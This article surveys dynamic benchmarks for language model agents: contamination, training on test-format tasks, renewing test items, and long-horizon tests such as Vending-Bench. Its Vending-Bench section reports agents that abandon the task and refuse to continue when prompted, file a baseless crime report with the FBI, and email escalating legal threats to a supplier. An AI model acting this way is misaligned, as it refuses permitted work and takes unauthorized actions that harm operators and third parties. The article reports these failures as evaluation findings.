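# Dynamic benchmarks for language model agents: long, abstract and underspecified tasks

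## Static benchmarks and how models are trained for them

Dynamic benchmarks are tests of artificial intelligence whose questions, surroundings or opponents change, so developers cannot prepare a system for them the way a student studies for a familiar exam. Since 2025 researchers have built many such tests for *agents*. An agent is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that acts in steps through tools and uses the results of each step to decide the next. Evaluators have also made the tasks longer, left agents to work out the rules, or given incomplete instructions. They made these changes mostly because of what happened to the older kind of test, the static benchmark.

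### What a benchmark consists of

*Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) divides a static benchmark into inputs, expected outputs and a scoring function that compares the model's outputs with the expected ones. One input in the survey is "Write a Python function to check if a number is prime." The expected outputs are the right answers for a list of numbers (yes for 7, no for 9), and the scoring function runs the model's code on the list and awards a point if every answer is correct. A few hundred such items make a benchmark, and a model's score is the average of its points. The benchmark is *static* if the tasks and the scoring function stay the same for every model and every date.

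*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds the requirement that a research community adopt the test as its common basis for comparing methods. The comparison usually appears on a *leaderboard*, a public ranking of models by score. The paper cites reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach the top of a single leaderboard.

Testing an agent differs from grading a single answer. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest agent as a loop in which the model calls tools repeatedly, guided by its objective and the results of earlier calls. An agent given the prime-number task would open a software project, find the right file, write the function, run it, read the error message and try again. There may be no final answer to compare with a key, so the scoring program checks the state of the files. An early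 mistake, such as editing the wrong file, spoils any later work that depends on it.

A model's score also depends on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Scores vary substantially from one harness to another, so in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) fixed one harness per benchmark before comparing two versions of a model.

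### Four problems that look alike

If a model gets the prime-number item and nearly everything else on the benchmark right, four things can make that result less informative than it looks. People often confuse them with one another.

The crudest is *exact contamination*: the very same sentence, perhaps with a solution attached, was in the training data. This is the student who got hold of the exam paper. It mostly happens by accident, because benchmarks are public and developers collect text from all over the internet, and it happens to conscientious teams too. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, examined Olmo 3, a model whose training data anyone can inspect. One of its training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test items of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. (The Olmo team has since fixed this.)

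*Contamination by rewording* is harder to define. In Chen and colleagues' example, the test item is the old request with a sentence added in front: "You are a helpful code assistant for Python." They acknowledge a debate over whether this counts as contamination, since recall and reasoning are hard to tell apart from outside, but decide that it does. A training exercise that requires a list of all primes below 1,000 would be harder to classify. It shares almost no wording with the test item, but a model that has learned to solve the exercise can also solve the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues call such pairs semantic duplicates. They searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a 1% sample of the earlier text. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competition programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python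 exercises much like the prime-number one.

Training on reworded test items inflates scores. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on rephrased test items matched GPT-4, then the leading model, on three widely used benchmarks. Those models saw a high concentration of rephrased items. Spiesberger and colleagues tested a realistic concentration, about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items, and scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, still rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Surprisingly, the rise appeared on items with no duplicate in the training data. Across their experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, although the comparison for MuSR is weak because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related test to begin with.

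Even duplicates, then, can teach a model something broader than the duplicated items. A model can also learn broader skills from *training on tasks of the same form*, where the developer has never seen the prime-number item or any paraphrase of it. Like a student working through practice papers, the model has practised on thousands of short Python exercises about leap years, palindromes and the like, and has learned conventions such as returning the value instead of printing it and handling edge cases. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, say that this is "not a malpractice". Among the 56 models they tested, those from after November 2023 beat older ones that had used the same amount of computing by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.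 When the researchers gave every model the same practice before the test, the newer models' lead disappeared.

A second experiment makes it unlikely that newer models led because they had memorised questions. They showed no such lead on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recast the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Since only the format had changed, the newer models were probably better at multiple-choice tests in general. Practising the format can also improve real ability. In the pejorative sense, *training for the test* means raising the score without an equal gain in the underlying ability.

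A benchmark reaches *saturation* when models do too well on it for their scores to rank them. This can happen without any fault in the training data, as models improve until every serious one writes the prime-number function correctly. Duffy (2025), in *Benchmarks Are Memes*, treats this as the natural end of a benchmark's life: one person has an idea for a test, others adopt it, developers train or test against it, and eventually people argue over 96% versus 98%. Contamination can make saturation happen sooner, but a saturated benchmark is not evidence of contamination.

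*AI in 2025* describes the year's apparent progress as "an unknown mixture" of real gains, hidden contamination and benchmark chasing. Nobody can tell from the leaderboard alone how much each contributed to a rising score.

### Why anything with an automatic score can become training material

Developers have long trained models on the form of a benchmark's tasks, but this became far more effective when they adopted *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes attempts like the better ones more likely. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka explains that "verifiable" means a deterministic procedure can label an answer correct or incorrect. No human has to write example answers or grade the model's. Willison (2025) says the trend started with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and by the end of 2025 nearly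 every other major laboratory had models of this kind.

Put a training task of this sort next to a benchmark item and the resemblance is hard to miss. *UI-Mate* (2026), which presents a model that operates graphical interfaces, describes a pipeline that builds training tasks automatically. Each task comes with an instruction, a starting state, a reference end state and a checking program *R*, and must satisfy

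*R*(starting state) = 0 and *R*(end state) = 1.

The properties that make a benchmark convenient to run also make it convenient to train on. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei writes that being able to verify solutions amounts to being able to create a training environment. Wei adds that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years could be checked quickly and objectively, and that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular.

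In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) argued that benchmarks are "almost by construction verifiable environments", so teams at the laboratories inevitably build training environments close to them. Karpathy also reported a general loss of trust in benchmarks that year. A developer can train a model to do well on the prime-number item without having the item itself, by using ten thousand generated exercises with test cases.

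The gains from such practice vary a good deal, and they do not always come from reinforcement learning. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a benchmark of 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model diagnoses failed training runs. Training on 1,200 worked solutions raised the score on the hard portion from 0.311 to 0.785. After a pilot with 15 steps of reinforcement learning, the score was 0.314. A longer run of 60 steps added almost nothing to the gains from the worked solutions on tasks of the same kind.

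This is partly because, in this sort of reinforcement learning, a model learns from differences between its attempts. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a task and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 43% of the time, and under pass-or-fail scoring the model then learns nothing from them. The run was also very short, at fifteen steps. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that only reinforcement learning inflates scores. Imitating good solutions can also help a model reach the target set by an automatic checker.

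Mehta and colleagues present the best case for training models on tasks in the same format as the benchmarks. They work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks and so has an interest in the result. They used reinforcement learning to train an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks in the two formats most common in coding benchmarks, after checking that none overlapped with the tests. The reward was the fraction of requested checks passed, so passing 3 out of 12 earned 0.25. If the model's change broke anything that had worked before, the reward was zero.

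Scores rose on all six benchmarks tested. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which shares a format with the training tasks, the score went from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, the trained model completed 5 of 20 tasks, while the original completed 1. This gain is more interesting because the agent has to build complete systems over several hours, which no training task involved, and the model had never used the harness in training. Four extra tasks in a single run is weak evidence, but the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.004) over the three independent sets of tasks released after the training data was complete. The model had apparently learned to finish work properly by keeping track of every requirement and testing more than the obvious cases. Most people would count that as ability, though all six benchmarks are programming tests with automatic checks.

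One response is to give every model the same training for a benchmark before comparing scores, as Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommend in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The approach is sound for models that outsiders can download, but they cannot freely retrain a model whose developer keeps it private. It also requires computing power and suitable training material.

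### How a static benchmark can be defended

Chen and colleagues list four defences, all of them against contamination.

The easiest defence is a *marker string* (researchers say "canary string"), a unique sequence of characters that benchmark makers put into their files. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the string, and a model that can reproduce it was evidently trained on the files. The defence works only if developers choose to filter. It also fails if someone copies the prime-number question into a forum post without the string.

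*Encryption* prevents web crawlers from reading the test as long as the key stays secret, but it adds computation and administrative work. The evaluator must still show the model the decrypted questions, which means sending them to the developer's servers if the model runs there.

With *withheld answers*, the questions are public but only the organisers can score a submission, as with GLUE, a collection of language tests from 2018. Outside researchers therefore cannot check the scoring or study the errors in detail. Withholding answers also gives almost no protection to some items, such as the prime-number question, because anyone who reads the question can write a correct solution and train on it. Keeping the questions secret as well would prevent this, but Wohnig and colleagues object that it would shift authority over what counts as progress to whoever curates the test.

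*Later detection* means looking for overlap after the fact. Careful developers now do this themselves. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks its 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Outsiders seldom have the training data, and common filters miss most rewordings. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, the best filter removed 6.5%. All the filters together removed about 11% of the duplicates for CodeForces and under 1% for MBPP.

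Researchers without access to a model's training data can test for contamination by rewording the questions and checking whether the score drops. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) warns against relying too heavily on this test, because rewording raised some results and lowered others, and memorising the original questions would explain only the drops. Some of the drops may only reflect sensitivity to wording.

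A developer who generates new Python exercises and trains a model on them passes all of these checks without cheating. Keeping a test secret also doesn't restore its difficulty once it has become easy.

### Two meanings of "dynamic"

The word "dynamic" covers two remedies. In the first, a benchmark's makers *renew the tasks between runs*. For example, an item might concern primes this month, and next month perfect squares or a problem from last week's programming contest. Chen and colleagues formalise this as a static benchmark plus a function that transforms it over time. Dynabench dates from 2021, and LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which draw on recent competitions and other new material, from 2024.

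In the other sense, *the environment or the opponents respond during the run*. In Vending-Bench, for instance, simulated suppliers reply to whatever the agent writes, so two runs soon diverge even from an identical start, and there is no fixed list of answers to leak.

A benchmark can be dynamic because its tasks are regularly replaced or because its environment responds to the model's actions. A monthly set of contest problems has only the first property, while a simulated shop that stays the same for years has only the second. Replacing tasks mainly reduces contamination. A responsive environment makes a memorised sequence of moves much less useful, and also tests abilities that a single question cannot, such as recovering from one's own mistakes. Developers can still train models on the same type of task in either case, and a public simulator with an automatic score is a ready-made training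 environment.

### The turn in 2025

The main change in 2025 was the spread of responsive tests for agents. Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business, appeared in February. Late that month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and described how the model played the Game Boy game Pokémon Red. The Information reported that the company set up a public Twitch stream after informal attempts at the game had become popular with its staff. The stream was more a demonstration than a benchmark, but spectators could judge progress without a leaderboard. By Futurism's count, the new model had won three of the game's badges, while an earlier model had got stuck in the starting area.

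In April, the nonprofit Sage opened the AI Village, where several models share a chat room and pursue an open-ended goal. Each model has its own computer, and the first goal was to raise money for charity. In August, Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, launched Game Arena with a chess tournament between language models.

These projects differ in whether their tasks are long-horizon, abstract or underspecified. A *long-horizon* task takes many dependent steps, and early decisions limit later ones. An *abstract* task has no familiar subject matter, so the agent must discover the rules or the goal by acting. An *underspecified* task has instructions that omit something the agent needs to do it well, so the agent has to ask, look it up or make a sensible guess.

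A task can be long, abstract or underspecified without having the other two properties. Running a vending machine takes a very long time, but each step is simple, the setting is familiar, and the goal is clearly to make money. A small puzzle with unlabelled buttons can be very abstract and take only ten moves. The prime-number request is short and familiar but slightly underspecified, because the programmer has not said what the function should do with 2.0 or with a 300-digit number.

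## Replacing the test questions

The most direct way to make a benchmark dynamic is to change its items before each round of testing. Chen and colleagues describe such a benchmark as a pair. One part is a seed dataset *D*, which is an ordinary static benchmark. The other is a transformation *T*, which turns the seed into a new test, so that the test at time *t* is

*D*ₜ = *T*ₜ(*D*).

If the seed contains the prime-number request, *T* might replace "prime" with "a perfect square" and work out the new answers. If the seed is empty, *T* has to create the whole test from other material. Either way, the quality of the new test depends mostly on *T*.

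### Where new items come from

Many benchmark makers use *recent material*, which appeared after the model's developer stopped collecting training data. LiveBench takes its questions from new mathematics competitions, preprints, news articles and datasets. Each monthly update replaces a sixth of the questions on average (*LiveBench*, 2024), so replacing the whole test takes about six months. Researchers still use LiveBench, and *Position* (2026) gathered results for 58 models across 21 of its datasets.

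LiveCodeBench collects dated problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. The dates also help evaluators look for contamination. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) reports that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, just before the model's release. GPT-4o's score fell on problems published after its official cutoff in November. The drop occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on the other sites stayed fairly smooth.

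Collecting such items takes continual human work, and Chen and colleagues point out that contest organisers may reuse old problems. A problem from last week's contest is new to today's models, but the next generation may train on it. ForecastBench avoids this by adding forecasting questions every day, from prediction markets and other sources. Nobody knows the answers when the questions are added, so the evaluator has to wait for them.

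*Rules and templates* can produce items in almost any quantity. GSM-Symbolic turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills the blanks at random. DyVal starts from a random graph in which each node's value depends on other nodes, converts the graph into sentences and asks for the value of the final node. A tiny item might read "*a* is 3, *b* is 5, *c* is the sum of *a* and *b*. What is *c*?" Adding nodes and links makes the item harder. Since a program computes the answer, the answer key is usually right. However, the items tend to be alike, because a rule varies only what its author left open. If the generated items are public, developers may also end up training models on thousands of items from the same rule as the test items.

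A language model can write more varied test questions. Auto-Dataset prompts a model to write questions in the style of an existing one, and related questions at different cognitive levels. In LLM-as-an-Interviewer, one model rewords an existing question, gives it to the model being tested, and writes follow-up questions based on the reply.

But models sometimes write faulty questions. Human annotators found that about 10% of the items in LatestEval, a reading test with model-written questions, were unfaithful to the source text or impossible to answer properly. With that many bad items, a two-point gap between good models means very little. Using a model as the interviewer adds a further risk, because the same model asks the questions and marks the answers.

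*Mixtures* combine these methods. LatestEval, for example, takes new articles from outlets such as the BBC and has a language model write the questions. DARG extracts the structure of the reasoning behind an existing problem, then alters that structure by fixed rules. A mixture can save labour and still produce new questions, but it can also have the faults of each method it combines, and a tenth of LatestEval's questions are defective.

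### Six criteria for a renewed test

Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for judging *T*, and conclude that existing dynamic benchmarks do not fully meet them. The most basic is *correctness*, the degree to which the new answer keys are right:

correctness = average over *i* of *S*(*Y*ᵢ, *G*(*X*ᵢ)).

Here *X*ᵢ and *Y*ᵢ are the questions and the answer key in version *i*. *G* is an oracle that returns the true answers (in practice, perhaps an expert), and *S* scores how well the key agrees with them.

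*Scalability* measures how much test material a given cost buys:

scalability = average over *i* of |*T*ᵢ(*D*)| / (|*D*| × Cost(*T*ᵢ)).

The bars denote the number of items, and the cost can be money, time or labour. If a seed of 100 items yields 1,000 new ones for $50, the result is 0.2. If experts write the same 1,000 items for $5,000, it is 0.002. Correctness and scalability often conflict, because checking items by hand makes them expensive.

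*Collision* is the overlap between two versions of the test:

collision rate = average over pairs *i* ≠ *j* of |*D*ᵢ ∩ *D*ⱼ| / |*D*|.

Suppose a template generates requests for a function that checks one of 20 number properties in one of 20 programming languages. With these 400 variants, two random tests of 100 items each will share 100 × 100 / 400 = 25 items on average, a collision rate of 25%. Adding one of 100 further requirements to each request raises the number of variants to 40,000 and lowers the average overlap to 0.25 items, or 0.25%.

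The difference grows with the number of old tests. Someone who had collected sixteen earlier tests would already have about 99 of the next test's 100 items if there were 400 variants, but about four if there were 40,000. LiveBench is updated gradually, so consecutive versions share roughly five-sixths of their questions and look poor by this measure, but versions six months apart should share few or none.

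*Stable complexity* means that new versions are about as hard as one another. With Ψ as a measure of difficulty,

stability = Var(Ψ(*D*ᵢ)),

where a low variance is good. Without it, nobody can tell whether a score fell because the model could no longer rely on memory or because the items got harder. The formula has a gap, though. If every new version is harder than the seed by the same amount, the variance is zero and scores still drop when an evaluator moves from the seed to the new test.

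*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) notes that LiveCodeBench's later contests are harder, so a model's score can fall after its cutoff date even if it has memorised nothing. The paper corrects for this with comparison models whose training data ends after the newest problem. Their training data covers the period on both sides of the tested model's cutoff, so a drop in their scores at that date reflects only the change in problems. The paper subtracts this drop from the tested model's drop to estimate how much is due to leakage.

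For one version of DeepSeek-V3, the estimate was about 5 points (confidence interval −1.3 to 11.5). The difference was larger at two dates in spring 2024 than at the model's actual cutoff in July, and the paper does not claim to have detected a leak there. The drops reported in 2024 are therefore weaker evidence of contamination than they seemed. Still, a general rise in difficulty alone would not explain why the drops occurred mainly on LeetCode.

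The last two criteria are looser. *Diversity* is how far new versions differ from the seed and from one another, and evaluators can estimate it by comparing word sequences. *Interpretability* is how easily a person can follow how *T* produced an item. Greater interpretability reduces the need to check every item by hand, and rules are more interpretable than language models.

### Renewing tasks for agents

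Renewing an agent's task means rebuilding a small working environment, with its files, accounts and checking program, which is slow to do by hand.

In *Claw-Eval-Live*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to keep the tasks close to what people currently want from agents. They start from the 500 most popular skills on ClawHub, a public collection of add-ons for agents. They group skills that serve similar goals, such as reconciling accounts or preparing for a meeting, and weight each group by its share of the total popularity, which influences how many task ideas it receives. They then build the tasks, with simulated business services, records and grading programs, and test them on pilot models.

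This left 157 usable candidates. To choose 105 of them, Li and colleagues discarded tasks that all the pilot models passed or all failed, and required at least one task from each family. An optimisation program then picked the set that best preserved a chosen ranking of the pilot models. The release stays fixed so that its scores remain comparable, and they plan to repeat the process every quarter.

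The optimisation step is a weakness because, if it selects tasks that agree with an earlier ranking, the final leaderboard will tend to repeat that ranking and so is not independent evidence for it. ClawHub downloads are also only a rough guide to demand, and Li and colleagues do not treat them as a measure of economic value.

In the spring 2026 release, the best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 66.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 63.8%. The graders examined logs and the final state of the records, so an agent could not pass merely by writing a convincing report. Every model passed at least 72.2% of the 18 tasks that involved repairing a local workspace, but none passed more than 59.8% of the 87 tasks in business services. The 13 models all had the same result on 46 of the 105 tasks, passing 19 and failing 27. These figures come from a single release, so they can't show whether the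 next one will be equally hard.

*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) presents BeTaL, a method for setting a benchmark's difficulty. It requires a task template with adjustable parameters and a program that can generate tasks and answers from it. A *designer* model proposes settings, the program generates a small test, and a *target* model takes it. The designer receives the score and adjusts the settings. After ten rounds, BeTaL keeps the settings that brought the target model's score closest to the level the user asked for.

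One of the three templates extends τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline customers' requests by searching and updating a database. The template's parameters include the number of actions, passengers and bags, and whether the customer wants the cheapest flight or the earliest arrival. For a hard test, the researchers asked for settings at which the target model, o4-mini, succeeds 25% of the time. They also asked for success rates of 50%, 75% and 90%.

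With GPT-5 as the designer, the average gap between the requested and actual score was 5.3 percentage points on a spatial reasoning test, 9.0 on an arithmetic test and 13.2 on the airline test. On the airline test, a user who asks for a 50% success rate might get 37% or 63%.

Dsouza and colleagues describe this as two to four times better than the alternatives, but the advantage depends on which alternative is compared. A random search that stores good settings had a gap of 8.4 points on spatial reasoning and 21.3 on the airline test. Each experiment had only three repetitions, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The feedback seems to matter. When GPT-5 chose settings for the spatial test without seeing any results, its average gap was 45.3 points, worse than the 25.4 from choosing at random.

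BeTaL can make an easy template hard again, as long as the template can produce harder tasks. It doesn't supply new kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.1 proposed a new set of parameters for the airline test, including how cooperative the customer is, but people still had to build them into the generator. The resulting tests were close to the requested difficulty at the harder levels, but missed it by up to 24 points at the easier ones.

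### Thirty months of fresh questions

Most papers on replacing test questions describe a method and a few trial runs, but in *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 60 models from June 2023 to December 2025. They collected about 78,000 exam questions from Chinese universities and used a language model to expand them to more than 220,000, for instance by turning a multiple-choice question into several fill-in-the-blank ones. Each run drew 1,000 questions from this private bank, about 100 from each of ten disciplines, and the system prevented questions from being reused across sessions. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 3.

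When Zhang and colleagues drew new samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions, the models' ranking stayed the same. This supports replacing test questions, since a test would be of little use if its results depended on which questions were drawn. Because models answer different questions, the team also reports each score relative to the best model's.

Yet the test still approached saturation, even with thirty months of unseen questions. The best model, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, scored 93.7 out of 100, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.2, and several others scored close to 90. Zhang and colleagues interpret this clustering near the top as a limit on current models' knowledge.

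The study's evidence of contamination in other benchmarks is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared their ranking of six models with those from two static benchmarks, AGIEval and C-Eval, and found correlations between 0.66 and 0.71. They attribute the differences to contamination. But no model moved more than two places, and with only six models the correlations are very imprecise.

To test for memorisation, they also hid parts of questions and counted how often each model could fill them in. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 224 of the C-Eval items and 179 of the private ones, while DeepSeek-V3 completed 136 and 80. Five of the six models completed more items on C-Eval than on the private bank. But on the English part of AGIEval, Claude Sonnet 4 completed only as many as on the private bank, and two other models completed fewer. The high counts on supposedly unseen questions suggest that models can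 often guess the missing words, or that some of the original exams were in their training data.

The team has since publicly released the whole bank of 220,000 questions. Other researchers can check the work, but developers can also train on the questions.

### Does renewal keep a benchmark useful?

*Static Benchmarks Are Broken* makes a strong case for replacing fixed test questions. Scores on well-known tests such as MMLU and GSM8K fall sharply when someone reorders the answers or rewords the questions, which the paper attributes to using fixed questions while models train on the whole web. It argues that generating items at the moment of testing removes contamination of individual items "by construction", and it considers the remaining problems of dynamic tests tractable.

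This is convincing for contamination, at least if the generator has enough variants, but contamination isn't the only reason benchmarks stop being useful. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for properties associated with saturation across 60 text benchmarks. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models, *s*₁ − *s*₅, divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 when the top models are too close together to tell apart, and 0 when they are far apart.

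By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The two best-known renewed tests were among them, as a comparison with three static ones shows. (Math-500 is a set of mathematics problems, TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions from many fields.)

| Benchmark | Renewed items | Gap between best and fifth-best model | Saturation index |
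|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Yes | 1.1 points | 0.99 |
| Math-500 | No | 1.0 points | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | Yes | 3.9 points | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 6.7 points | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | 11.4 points | 0.22 |

These values depend heavily on how the formula counts a benchmark's items. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items to keep very large benchmarks from dominating, so a test of 1,000 questions counts as about 32. With the full number, LiveBench's index would be about 0.70, but LiveCodeBench's would be close to zero. Akhtar and colleagues found that using the full number keeps the order of the 60 benchmarks much the same, but only 18% stay in the same one of five saturation bands. The evidence that LiveBench is saturated is therefore fairly solid, but LiveCodeBench's result depends too much on the square root to be reliable.

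LiveBench's leading models scored around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, meaning that the test fails to separate the best models even though they haven't mastered it. Replacing a sixth of the questions with others of similar difficulty doesn't widen the gaps between the models' scores.

Benchmarks with hidden test data were not less saturated either, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to settle the question. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. This is only a correlation, and the groups differed in age, so expert writing may not have caused the difference. When the researchers considered all the properties together, age and size were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. They still recommend renewing benchmarks regularly, though they did not test renewal.

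GPQA, a static set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, shows how long careful writing can keep a test useful. GPT-4 initially scored 38.8%. On a podcast by Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs benchmarks, Greg Burnham argued that models saturated GPQA only in the winter of 2025, two years after its creation. He credits the effort that went into the questions. Several experts reviewed each one, and specialists tried questions from one another's fields to make sure that, for example, physicists found the chemistry hard. Scores jumped when OpenAI's o1 appeared, but models still had room to improve on GPQA, unlike on some supposedly hard mathematics tests.

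One long-lived test doesn't prove that static tests can last, but it suggests that a test stays useful longer if its questions are hard, not just new, because new questions don't help rank models that can all answer them.

### Practice on the same type of item

Even a difficult renewed test is vulnerable to training on similar questions, which the collision rate doesn't measure. Two 100-item tests drawn from the template with 40,000 variants share an average of 0.25 questions, so memorising last month's answers barely helps a model. But a developer who knows the template can generate 10,000 variants and train on them. Even if the developer removes every item that appears in the next test, the model has learned which number properties come up and what the checks test. Surge AI's training and the Olmo 3 experiments both raised scores on items the models had not seen.

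Whether such practice spoils the test depends on how much *T* can vary. Practising on thousands of different contest problems probably makes someone a better programmer, so a higher score on LiveCodeBench would be deserved, but practising on one template with a few blanks may only make them better at that template. Both tests could have a collision rate near zero, so diversity is the more informative criterion here. A benchmark maker can increase diversity by writing new templates, gathering tasks from new sources, or pitting models against opponents that adapt to them.

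## Tasks that run for thousands of steps

Most of the renewed tests above still end after one answer or a short piece of work. In a longer task, early decisions limit later ones. For example, an agent that spends all its money on crisps on Monday cannot buy lemonade on Tuesday. Feedback on a decision can also arrive weeks later. The record of events becomes too long for the model to read at once, and the agent then loses whatever it did not write down. The agent also has more chances to make errors, and an early error can affect many later steps.

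### How errors add up

The simplest model of a long task is a chain of *n* steps. Each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failed step makes the task fail. The chance of success is then *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A kinder model lets the agent repair a share *r* of its errors before they do harm. The chance of success becomes

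(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

If an agent makes an error on one step in a hundred but repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. Its chance of finishing 100 steps then rises from about 37% without repairs to about 90%.

| Steps | No repairs | Nine errors in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 5,000 | practically zero | 0.7% |

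Repairing nine errors in ten therefore lets the agent work about ten times as long at the same risk of failure. But to have a 50% chance of completing 5,000 steps, it could make no more than about one unrepaired error per 7,200 steps on average.

Real agents fit neither model exactly. Some steps matter far more than others, and an agent can only repair an error it notices. Errors also cluster, because an agent that writes down a false belief keeps acting on it. In many long tasks, no single error causes failure, just as a shop that places one bad order earns less that month but stays open.

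### Inside Vending-Bench

With Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson tried to separate length from difficulty by choosing a business in which each job is easy. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

The agent looks for wholesalers with a search engine and emails them. Overnight, GPT-4o writes the replies, using information from the web about the real companies. To place an order, the agent must give the products, quantities, delivery address and an account number, and the goods arrive some days later. The agent cannot touch the machine itself, so it instructs a second agent to stock the shelves, collect the cash and set the prices. Each use of a tool advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

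A formula simulates customer demand. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly demand reacts to price). With an elasticity of −1.5, for example, a price 10% above the reference price cuts sales by 15%. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, and adds random noise.

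At each step the model receives only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of the record. The agent has a scratchpad and two small databases for keeping older information. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, uses about 25 million tokens and takes five to ten hours of real time. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes its cash, the coins still in the machine, and the unsold stock at wholesale prices.

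Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times in early 2025. They also had one person with no prior knowledge of the task play for five hours through a chat interface.

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling on day 67 | n/a |
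| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The comparison with the human is rough because runs ended after a certain number of messages rather than days. The human reached day 67, while Sonnet's runs lasted about 120 days on average. Sonnet still made more profit per day, roughly $14 compared with the human's $5.

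The variation between runs is more informative than the averages. Sonnet sold 1,560 items in an average run and none in its worst. If errors were independent and each cost a little money, they would mostly average out over 2,000 messages, and five runs of the same model would end with similar sums. Something other than accumulated small mistakes must have made the bad runs so much worse than the good ones.

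In the transcripts, the trouble usually starts when the agent orders the machine restocked on the morning of the expected delivery date given in a supplier's email. The goods arrive only later that day, so the second agent reports an error. Waiting a few hours would solve the problem, but many agents instead conclude that something has gone badly wrong.

In its shortest run, Sonnet announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI and refused to carry on each time the harness prompted it to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods had arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping the money. It then emailed legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in ordinary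 sentences instead of making them.

Few agents recovered. At message 245, one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared that its business had failed. About 840 messages later, it noticed the date on an old delivery email, restocked the machine and began selling again. A fixed repair rate describes this poorly, because one false belief about a delivery led to hundreds of wasted steps before a single observation corrected it.

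### Was it a lack of memory?

Backlund and Petersson argue that the breakdowns do not come simply from a full context window, the text the model sees at each step. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day a model's sales stopped and the day its window filled up.

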